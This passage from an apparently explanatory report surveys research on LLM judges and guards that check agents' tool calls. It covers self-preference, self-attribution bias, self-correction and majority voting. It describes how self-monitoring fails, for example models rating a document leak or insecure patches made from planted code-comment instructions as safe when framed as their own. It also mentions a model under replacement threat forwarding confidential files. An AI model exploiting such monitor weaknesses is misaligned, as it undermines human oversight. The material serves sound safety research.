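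That last case shows the control's main weakness, which is that two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. A strong model's mistakes may be subtler than the substitutes', in which case some of its surplus reflects how convincing those mistakes are. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, once using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge and once using only substitutes from models of similar accuracy. The results were noisier but consistent with the main analysis, which makes it more likely that some favouritism is real. There may still have been differences in how persuasive each model's argument for the wrong answer was.

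A developer who wants to know whether a self-judge is safe should still look at the harmful rate before the subtraction, because a judge that misses half of its own mistakes misses them whatever the reason. The subtraction helps the developer choose a remedy. Disguising who wrote an answer can remove only the surplus left after the subtraction, not the errors a judge makes because it can't identify the right answer.

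### Checking one item at a time

The studies described so far asked the judge to compare two answers, but a guard usually checks one call. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested a task closer to the guard's. Each judge read one output and one criterion, such as "no commas" or "passes this unit test", and answered whether the output met it. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced outputs and judged one another's.

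The measure is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes failures by models from unrelated families. A lenient judge that passes everyone's failures equally often therefore scores 1. The following figures come from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where running the code showed which tests it failed.

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
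|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It caught almost every failure in unrelated models' code but missed more than a third of the failures in its own. This is probably the most worrying result for self-judging in the self-preference literature, and an overall accuracy figure would not show it.

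The effect is much weaker elsewhere. On IFEval, which tests simple formatting instructions, GPT-5 wrongly passed 7 of its own 32 failures, a ratio of 1.5 (95% interval 0.5 to 2.5). On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain, while the two Llama 4 judges were stricter with themselves than with others. Pombal and colleagues also found considerably more self-preference on IFEval when the judge compared two outputs than when it checked criteria or gave a single score.

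GPT-5's mistakes may just be harder to spot. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them, and compared GPT-5's code only with code that was similarly hard to judge. The ratio fell from 20 to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and to zero in the easiest. They also compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B, with wide intervals.

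These controls still leave a simple explanation open. Suppose GPT-5 misreads a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it judges it. It will pass the code even if it has no preference for its own output. Grouping by average difficulty can't remove this effect, because the other 11 judges didn't necessarily misread the problem in the same way. A fairer control would be another model's code containing the same misreading, like the substitutes with the same wrong answer that Roytburg and colleagues used.

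### Models from the same family

Some judges are also lenient towards related models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical method for measuring self-bias that uses verdicts from third-party judges to account for differences in quality. Pombal and colleagues cite it as one of several studies showing that judges favour themselves or related models. Roytburg and colleagues object that the method doesn't separate deserved preference from harmful preference, so the practical harm remains unclear.

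The LiveCodeBench results isolate the harmful part of this preference because they count only failures. GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to pass failing code from its relative GPT-OSS-120B as failing code from an unrelated model. The ratio was 9.0 when GPT-OSS-120B judged GPT-5's code, higher than the 6.0 when it judged its own. It was 1.6 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged Claude Haiku 4.5, and 1.2 when the two Llama models judged each other.

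If a judge were lenient because it recognised its own work, it should be most lenient towards itself. The GPT-OSS-120B result therefore fits better with related models misunderstanding the same problems. A developer who replaces a self-judge with another model from the same family may gain little.

Roytburg and colleagues found small family effects in their reanalysis. Leaving models from the judge's own family out of the pool of substitutes hardly changed the measured surplus, which should have risen if judges favoured bad answers from their own family. The judges were older and mostly smaller than the GPT models above, which may explain why the results differ.

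### Possible causes

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges prefer text they recognise as their own. Models that were better at picking out their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. In the same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the cause is familiarity, which one can measure by perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), this is

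$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i)\Bigr)$$

where $p(t_i)$ is the probability the judge assigns to token $i$ given the text before it. If the judge gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because the model built it from tokens it considered likely. On this account, a judge would prefer anyone's text that reads like its own.

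Pombal and colleagues tested both ideas, and also whether long outputs were the cause. They recomputed the ratio for outputs with similar values of each property. If familiarity were the only cause, for example, the ratio should fall to 1 among outputs of similar perplexity.

| Outputs compared | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter of the judge's own outputs | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
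| Longest quarter | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
| Quarter with the lowest perplexity | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Own outputs the judge recognised | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Own outputs it did not recognise | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Recognition separates the LiveCodeBench cases most clearly. The preference disappears when the judge doesn't identify the code as its own, but this is only a correlation. Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written the output, and a judge may be more likely to answer yes when the code seems correct. If so, missing an error would lead the judge both to claim the code as its own and to pass it.

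The perplexity test is weaker than it appears because almost all of a judge's own outputs fall in the lowest quarter by perplexity, leaving little to compare in the other three. Even within the lowest quarter, the judge's own text may be more familiar to it than the rest. The ratio of 1.48 is evidence against familiarity as the whole explanation, but familiarity may still play a part. Length matters a great deal for code but hardly at all for formatting instructions, which would make sense if errors are harder to find in long programs.

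An experiment that changes the text is more informative than a correlation. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, with little change to their meaning. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Surface style therefore seems to cause part of the effect, either because it lets the judge recognise its own writing or because familiar wording looks better to it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it predates the control for guessing.

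The best-supported cause of the larger part of the measured self-preference, which the control removes, is the judge's uncertainty. On questions the judge had got wrong, Roytburg and colleagues measured how evenly it split its probability between the two answers. Judges that were unsure about their own answers were about equally unsure about the substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that the cause of the unreliable verdicts was present whether or not the judge had written one of the answers.

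Style-based favouritism should probably matter less for bare tool calls than for prose, while shared mistakes should matter just as much. The call `Vehicle_Details({"vehicle_id": "657356933"})` has almost no style for a judge to recognise or find familiar, but a model that misreads the search results can still choose the wrong car and then judge that choice correct. Both expectations are inferred from work on text and code. *AgentJudgeBench*, in which GPT-5.4 judged its own tool calls as well as other models', is one of the few places to check them.

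### Remedies

Letting the judge reason before it gives a verdict is the best-tested remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared verdicts that consisted of a single letter with verdicts that followed a step-by-step explanation. They also tested versions of the models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the harmful rates were:

| | Maths | Knowledge questions | Programming |
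|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Short explanation first | 56.2% | 57.1% | 30.1% |
| Long reasoning (DeepSeek version) | 34.6% | 55.9% | 5.4% |

The first two rows use the same model, so the drop of 15 to 20 points is a fair measure of the effect of explaining first. The third row changes both the model and the amount of reasoning, and the DeepSeek version judged a different set of answers, its own, so it is unclear how much of the further drop comes from reasoning.

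Later studies suggest that reasoning makes judges more accurate but does not make them favour their own output less. In the reanalysis by Roytburg and colleagues, the controlled surplus on maths problems was 18.9 points with reasoning and 9.4 without it for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 18.4 with reasoning and −2.8 without it for a 14-billion-parameter one. Llama-3.1-8B showed no surplus with or without reasoning. Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern on IFEval when they set Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort explicitly. Its accuracy rose from 84% at the default setting to 92% even at low effort, while its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 1.5 and 1.7 at every effort level. The intervals overlap, so the increase for Claude may be noise, but there is no sign of a decrease.

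These results are compatible because a ratio can rise while both error rates fall, if the judge improves faster at spotting other models' mistakes than its own. A guard benefits from catching more bad calls even if a disproportionate share of those it still misses are its own, so reasoning is still useful.

Activation steering changes the judge's internal activations instead of its prompt. While the model reads and judges, the developer adds a fixed vector to those activations to push it away from favouring itself. *Breaking the Mirror*, by Roytburg, Nguyen and colleagues, proposed this for self-preference in September 2025. The later control showed that most cases in which a judge prefers its own worse answer reflect plain uncertainty. Roytburg and colleagues warn that steering with a vector derived from all such cases may therefore target the wrong thing. Steering also requires access to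 the model's internals, so developers can't use it on judges available only through a company's API.

A vote among judges from several model families reduces the effect of any one judge's leniency towards its own output. Pombal and colleagues combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's code and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude's. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant. The vote doesn't remove the bias entirely, partly because the judges make some of the same mistakes. The five judges agreed more often than chance about which failures to pass, even on tests that every model's code had failed, where any pass is an error.

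## Does a model judge an action more mildly when it appears as its own?

A judge has self-attribution bias if it rates the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents the action as the judge's own. Self-preference does not depend on that presentation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested for the bias on code and tool use, so the study is more relevant to guards than most work on self-preference.

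### One call in three places

Suppose the car rental agent books the car before the user has agreed to the price. The study's three prompt formats would present that call as follows.

| Format | Where the call appears | How the model comes to rate it |
|---|---|---|
| New context | A user's message in a fresh conversation contains `Book_Vehicle({"vehicle_id": "657356933"})` as a proposed call | The same message asks for a risk rating from 0 to 10 |
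| Same turn | The model writes `Book_Vehicle({"vehicle_id": "657356933"})` in its reply | The user asked for a call and a rating together, so the rating follows in the same reply |
| Previous turn | An earlier reply by the model contains `Book_Vehicle({"vehicle_id": "657356933"})` | The user's next message asks the model to rate the call above |

The call is identical in all three rows, and none has to include the words "you wrote this". In the last two formats, the call appears in the model's own part of the conversation, so the model can infer that it made the call.

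For each action $i$, the researchers subtract the rating in the new context from the rating in one of the other formats:

$$\Delta_i = r_i^{\text{self}} - r_i^{\text{base}}$$

If a model gives the booking a risk of 8 in a new context and 5 when asked afterwards, $\Delta$ is −3. A negative value for risk, or a positive value for correctness, means the model was more lenient when the action appeared as its own.

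The researchers also varied where the actions came from. In the on-policy condition, the judge rates actions that the same model generated. In the off-policy condition, it rates actions by another model or a person, inserted into the conversation as if the judge had just written them. The off-policy condition is a control, because if ratings became milder only because a follow-up question sounds less severe than a fresh request, they should become milder for off-policy actions too.

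The on-policy condition is only approximate in the same-turn format, because the researchers reused actions from a model that had not also been asked for a rating. They think this may have made the effect smaller than it would be in real use.

### What the models had to judge

Khullar and colleagues report ten models but list eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B from Google, and GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and two sizes of GPT-OSS from OpenAI. The newest models are from 2025.

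Two of the datasets use SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. In the first, a model writes a patch for an issue and rates the patch's correctness, and the project's tests show whether it works. The researchers chose issues that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve, to get plenty of wrong patches.

For the second, they planted comments in the code that looked like maintainers' notes and asked for something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted instruction. The judge then rated each patch's security risk or assessed whether the project should accept it.

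The other two main datasets involve tools. In the first, a model handles company email while under threat of replacement, and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. The second has 200 fixed computer-use scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. The researchers also ran simpler tests on essays, stories and multiple-choice questions.

### Worse ratings where they matter most

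On code correctness, AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same turn. This means the judge ranked a broken patch above a working one about 1%, 8% and 11% of the time, respectively, counting ties as half. The ranking got worse because ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones. If all ratings had risen by the same amount, AUROC would not have changed and a higher threshold would have solved the problem.

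In one of the insecure-code settings, the judge was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction when the patch appeared as its own. Every patch in that dataset was insecure, so every approval was a mistake. A fivefold increase could be from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, so a developer would need the actual rates to know how often a guard would fail.

The most extreme changes came from the email scenarios. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. A guard with any threshold between those scores would block the leak in the first format and allow it in the second. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

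Only the code-correctness setting has ground truth for checking which rating was right. In the other settings, a milder rating shows that the judge is inconsistent, but it takes a separate argument to show that the stricter rating was better. That argument is easy to make for leaked documents and for patches that the researchers chose because they were insecure, but harder for essays about ethical dilemmas.

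An earlier workshop version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), reports results for 65 high-risk computer-use scenarios, such as clicking a phishing link. The mean harm rating fell from 82 to 61 out of 100 when the model was made to take the action and then asked to rate it in a follow-up question. The unrounded drop was 20.4 points (95% interval 18.4 to 22.4). The abstract describes this as "20% less risky", but the drop is about 25% of the starting score.

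It's unclear which of the two self-attributing formats is worse, so developers have no good reason to treat either as the safe one. Both versions of the study conclude that the bias is strongest when the model acts and rates in the same turn. The AUROC figures fit that conclusion, but the same-turn drop in the workshop version's computer-use results was only 15.6 points, and approvals of insecure code rose especially sharply in the previous-turn format.

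Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently raise or lower its bias toward its own actions. Longer reasoning sometimes weakened the bias, and they think this may be because the model's earlier action then looks less like something it has just produced.

### Do words about authorship matter?

Khullar and colleagues presented an insecure patch in a new context and varied only whether it was attributed to the judge itself, another model, or nobody. The average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. They fell much further when the patch appeared in the model's own turn and the model had written it.

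*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found that a label alone does affect scores. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a shared pool of 200. The elements were written beforehand, so the choices carried no trace of a model's writing style. The judges then scored the choices from 1 to 7, with each one labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher under the "your own selection" label, and the increase was about the same whether or not the label was true.

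All ten judges gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own than to choices labelled as another model's. Compared with unlabelled scores, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for choices labelled as its own and left its scores for those labelled as another model's nearly unchanged. GPT-5.5 instead lowered its scores for choices labelled as another model's. Most of the other judges did both.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10, so the results that Khullar and colleagues describe as close together could include an effect nearly as large. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the overall score rose by only 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, and the feasibility score fell by 0.1. A label also has more room to affect scores for story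 elements, which have no correct answer, than scores for patches, which either pass their tests or don't.

*Who Flips?* (2026) also found an effect of stated authorship when it presented seven models with arguments against their answers. Telling a model that the argument was its own raised the share of answers it changed by 7.1 percentage points on average, although the increase for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.5 points. It therefore makes sense to leave authorship out of a judge's prompt, but that alone won't remove the larger effect of asking for the judgment in the agent's own conversation.

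### Why fixed test cases can miss the bias

Developers usually test a guard by running it on actions they have collected and labeled as good or bad. These actions come from other models, people or older logs, so the test is off-policy. But in use, a self-judge rates actions it has just generated.

Khullar and colleagues report that on code correctness, AUROC in the off-policy condition was 0.99 for both the same-turn and the previous-turn format, compared with the 0.89 and 0.92 given above for the judge's own patches. A developer who saw only the off-policy results would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a new context.

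The threshold can also be too lenient for the judge's own work. Suppose a guard accepts patches rated 6 or higher, and the ratings of broken patches in the developer's test are normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. About 7% of them get through. If the judge rates its own broken patches 2 points higher, about 31% of those get through, and the developer could not have seen this from the test.

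The paper's figure caption and main text give different accounts of who judged the code, and both leave another possible explanation for the gap between conditions. According to the caption, GPT-5 rated its own code in the on-policy condition, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the off-policy condition. According to the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. If the caption is right, the judge changed between the two conditions, and part of the gap could come from Claude being the better judge of that code. If the text is right, the patches changed, and one set may have been harder to judge. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 between formats within the on-policy condition doesn't depend on this comparison.

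Better support comes from the tests in which models rated one another's patches. Across the combinations of judge and author, the difference between formats was largest when the two were the same model, so the wording of the follow-up question is unlikely to explain the effect.

Fixed examples sometimes reveal the bias, though. The phishing scenarios were off-policy, and ratings still dropped by 20 points. The essays were also off-policy, but their results are inconsistent. According to the main text, milder ratings were more common than stricter ones, yet in a ranking of the models by average shift, seven out of ten are labeled as more critical of themselves. An off-policy test can therefore give useful evidence of the bias, but failing to find it is only weak evidence that the guard is safe.

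Khullar and colleagues also tested only short tasks, not sessions with many turns or long ones in which the surrounding program replaces old messages with a summary. The bias could be weaker in those sessions because the action is further back, or stronger because the model has done more work that depends on it.

### Does a new context remove the whole gap?

A new context removes the signs of authorship, but the judge is still the same model. In an online discussion of the study, Wu, who works on a method called Confessions that asks a model to report on its own behaviour, asked whether models are also more lenient with themselves than with *other* models. He pointed out that the answer needs a control, because one model may simply act worse than another. If $S(A,B)$ is the average suspicion that model $A$ assigns to model $B$'s actions, the comparison he proposed is between

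$$\frac{S(M,M') + S(M',M)}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{S(M,M) + S(M',M')}{2}$$

Each model appears once as judge and once as actor in each average, so a strict judge or a badly behaved actor affects both averages equally. If the second average is lower, the models are more lenient with themselves.

The study's lead author replied with a chart of the ratings for code. In a new context, the models rated their own patches about as strictly as other models' patches. The lead author called any leniency minimal but gave no figure for Wu's comparison. A co-author had already guessed that who wrote the action would barely affect the ratings in a new context. But in the previous-turn format, which Confessions also uses, the models rated their own patches more favourably.

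A new context seems to remove most of the gap in average ratings, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that the model has in both conversations. Such a misunderstanding is one possible reason GPT-5 missed so many failures in its own code in the tests by Pombal and colleagues.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found little benefit from having a model check its own work in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then looked for errors, either in the session where it had written the text or in a new one that showed only the text. F1 was 28.6% in the new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

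The reviewer in the old session could also see the original request. When Song included the request in a new session, F1 was 23.8%, lower than in the old session. However, the errors were planted, not made by the model. If self-attribution bias mostly applies to a model's own mistakes, this design would miss much of it.

The first version of the paper reported a significant advantage for the new session, but that advantage disappeared when Song removed one run whose findings appeared almost word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The difference was clearer for a second review. Asking again in the old session, with the first review still visible, gave an F1 of 21.7%, significantly below the 28.6% in a new session, although those two reviews also differed in language.

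Some developers already separate acting from judging. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a code-review system at the company GA technologies, which starts its reviewing agents without the conversation history of the agent that calls them. The evidence from code and tool use makes this a sensible default, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

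The idea that models are bad at checking their own work predates this research on guards. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to reconsider their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models struggled to improve, and sometimes their accuracy fell. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If it then changes 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, it loses 8 and gains 4, and its score falls to 76.

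That result doesn't tell us whether the models lacked the knowledge to find their mistakes or had it and failed to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If the reply so far claims that 1 + 1 is 3, for example, the model may simply stop there, but if the user makes the same claim, the model corrects it. The measure is

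$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovers from 60% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only about 21% of the same errors in its own reply.

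This failure differs from a lenient rating because nobody asked the models to check anything. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Asking a model to rate an action also prompts it to look again, so the 64.5% figure probably overstates how much a self-judge would miss. Tsui doesn't claim that authorship is the cause, because the two conditions differ in the error's position as well as in whose turn contains it.

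Moving the models' naturally occurring errors into the user's message led the models, most of them older, to catch only 4.3–10.8% of those errors. Tsui treats this share as a lower bound on the errors they had the knowledge to fix. They missed the rest whether the error appeared in the user's message or in their own output, perhaps because they didn't know the right answer.

Since 2023, newer training methods have made some models better at correcting their own errors. In Tsui's tests, models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot for errors in their own replies. A version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek had trained this way solved 91.6% of one set of maths problems after an error in its own reply and 88.9% after the same error in the user's message. These results are evidence against the general claim that models can't correct themselves. They don't contradict the finding that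 reasoning doesn't eliminate self-attribution bias, because correcting a reply while writing it is a different task from rating a finished action.

Seeing its earlier answer can also make a model stick to it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and asked again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Some of the changes in the hidden condition are random variation between two attempts, so bias doesn't explain the whole gap.

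The models in that study also gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule justifies. A follow-up question could therefore distort a self-judge's verdict in either direction. The model may defend its action when asked neutrally for a rating, but abandon a correct action when told that another model disagrees.

### Cheap follow-up questions and the cache

Developers have a practical reason to ask for the judgment in the same conversation. When a model reads text, it computes intermediate results for every token, and the serving program can store them in a KV cache. A follow-up question reuses these results, so the program has to process only the question. A new context starts with different text, and each token's results depend on everything before it, so the program has to compute them again. Khullar and colleagues warn that asking in the same conversation probably makes the model a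 worse judge.

One shortcut is to copy stored results from the agent's context into the judge's. *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the program takes the results computed while several agents wrote their answers, adjusts their positions and joins them for a judge. The copied results still reflect the text that came before each answer in the agent's conversation, so they differ from what the judge would compute by reading the answers itself. They might also carry signs of whose turn the text was in, since Tsui found that models represent this internally.

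A judge in a separate conversation can also keep its own cache, so that it reads the agent's record once and processes only the new text at each later check. *AgentTrust* (2026) estimates that this would save 87% of the tokens over a 50-turn session, compared with reading the full record every time. The estimate comes from a simulation that called no model, and it assumes that nearly all new text is added at the end, because an edit in the middle forces the judge to reread.

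## What does asking the same model several times add?

A language model's output is partly random, so a self-judge that approves a bad tool call might reject the same call on the next attempt. Self-consistency samples the judgment several times and takes the majority verdict. This removes only occasional mistakes, so it helps less when more of the model's mistakes recur in nearly every sample.

### How self-consistency works

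Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for arithmetic and common-sense questions. The developer prompts the model to reason before answering, samples many responses with some randomness, and then ignores the reasoning and counts the final answers. If $a_i$ is the final answer in sample $i$ of $m$, the method returns

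$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

which is just the answer with the most votes. If five samples end in 42, 42, 36, 42 and 40, the result is 42, even if the three winning samples got there by different routes. The bet is that correct reasoning tends to converge on one answer while mistakes scatter.

Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of a set of school maths problems by voting over 40 sampled answers per question, up from 56.5% when it gave one answer by always choosing the most likely next token. The much smaller UL2-20B gained only 3.2 points. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of the whole response made almost no difference, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

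Wang and colleagues point out that the method needs either a fixed set of answers or a good measure of whether two outputs agree. A judge's yes-or-no verdict meets the first condition, but tool calls take more work to compare.

### When do two tool calls count as the same?

Suppose the car rental agent samples these two calls:

`Search_Cars({"pickup": "PER", "dropoff": "BNE", "days": 3})`

`Search_Cars({"dropoff": "BNE", "days": 3.0, "pickup": "PER"})`

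Two calls can differ as text but run the same search, so the program should convert calls to a standard form before counting them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a procedure for comparing a model's calls with an answer key. The procedure sorts the argument names, writes numbers in one format, and sorts the calls if their order doesn't matter. Two plans then match only if their function names, arguments and structure are identical. The same procedure works for comparing one sample with another.

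The developer still has to decide which differences matter. The agent can look up Perth and Brisbane in either order, but it can't ask for a vehicle's details before searching for vehicles. Converting numbers to one format is safe for a count of days but not for a booking reference, where 0071 and 71 may be different bookings. Argument values can also mean the same thing in different words, such as "Perth Airport" and "PER". *UniACE* (2026) leaves such cases to a model judge, with a prompt that requires exact function names but accepts equivalent values. The count then depends on a second judge that can also make mistakes.

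If matching is too strict, almost every sample is unique and there is no majority. *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (2024) found that this makes exact-match voting unsuitable for agents with many possible actions. Voting works well for a call whose only argument is an ID, but less well for an email or a shell command, which can be written in many ways.

After finding the majority, the program should run one of the sampled calls instead of asking a model to write a merged version. In *Sherlock* (2025), selecting an existing output scored 71.4% on a set of tool tasks, while generating a new one with the same judge model scored 39.7%. Part of that gap came from the choice of judge, since a general-purpose model was better at writing merged calls.

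Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling*, applied voting at each step of multi-turn tool tasks. The model proposes several next actions from the same point. If they all match, the program executes that action. Otherwise, it either takes the majority action or asks the model to choose among the candidates. Voting was more accurate and steadier than letting the model choose, and a few samples worked nearly as well as many. The model's own choice did not reliably improve with more candidates, perhaps because it had trouble comparing a long list. So when a model has already produced several candidates, counting them seems better than asking the model to judge them. Hao and colleagues consider voting less suitable for agents that act by writing code.

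Sampling several calls is harmless as long as the program executes only the winning one, but sampling whole runs is riskier because three complete runs of a booking agent could book three cars.

### What can a vote gain?

Take a judge that is right 80% of the time on every call, and suppose its errors are independent from one attempt to the next. A majority of three is right if all three verdicts are right or exactly two are:

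$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

Voting raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as voters are added, provided that each is better than chance and votes independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) restates the theorem for model judges.

If all three verdicts are always the same, the vote adds nothing and accuracy stays at 80%. For a case in between, suppose that 70% of the time the three verdicts copy a single draw, and otherwise they are independent. Accuracy is then

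$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.896 \approx 0.829$$

Most of the gain has gone. The quantity that changed is the error correlation, which measures how far two judges, or two samples of one judge, go wrong on the same cases. If each is wrong with probability $q$ and both are wrong with probability $P_{\text{both}}$, it is

$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{both}} - q^2}{q(1-q)}$$

With $q = 0.2$, two verdicts are both wrong 4% of the time if they are independent ($\rho = 0$) and 20% of the time if they are identical ($\rho = 1$). In the copying example, both are wrong 15.2% of the time, so $\rho = 0.7$.

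If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth roughly $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges. Three verdicts with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.25 independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten different judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones.

This conversion describes how precise an average of the verdicts is. It doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right, and the difference matters for repeated sampling. One model's attempts on a single call are independent draws, but their errors correlate across many calls because some calls are harder for the model than others. The table compares two judges that are both right 80% of the time overall.

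| Number of verdicts | Right 80% of the time on every call | Right 95% of the time on three quarters of calls, 35% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.8% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 77.8% |
| Very many | 100% | 75.0% |

In the last column, voting makes the judge almost perfect on easy calls and almost always wrong on hard ones. Beyond a handful of verdicts, it loses more on the hard calls than it gains on the easy ones, and the vote ends up less accurate than a single verdict. The error correlation here is 0.42. If the same correlation came from copying, as in the earlier example, a majority of three would be right 85.6% of the time instead of 81.5%, so a developer can't judge how much voting helps from the correlation alone.

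Voting over repeated samples can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from each of two small models on each of the 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because accuracy can fall by at most 20 points on a question the model answers correctly 20% of the time, but can rise by up to 60 points on a question where the correct answer is the most common one, with 40% of the samples.

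One way to use fewer samples is to take a few first and draw all 64 only if those few disagree. Bahuguna tried this with eight initial samples, which reduced the number of samples by about a third but did not change accuracy, because agreement did not reliably indicate correctness. Among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. These are small models, and the questions were much too hard for them, so the figures are probably close to a worst case.

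### Voting or abstaining

With agents, abstaining when the samples disagree has worked better than voting. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models as agents that could search for documents, retrieve them and submit an answer. Each model attempted the same 200 questions ten times. The table shows the results of drawing three of those runs and either taking the majority answer or answering only when all three agreed.

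| Model | One run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added between 0.1 and 2 points. Mehta explains that an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong path, so its errors are systematic. Errors were more systematic in Claude, the stronger of the two models Mehta gives figures for. Claude behaved consistently across runs on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama, which gained the most from voting.

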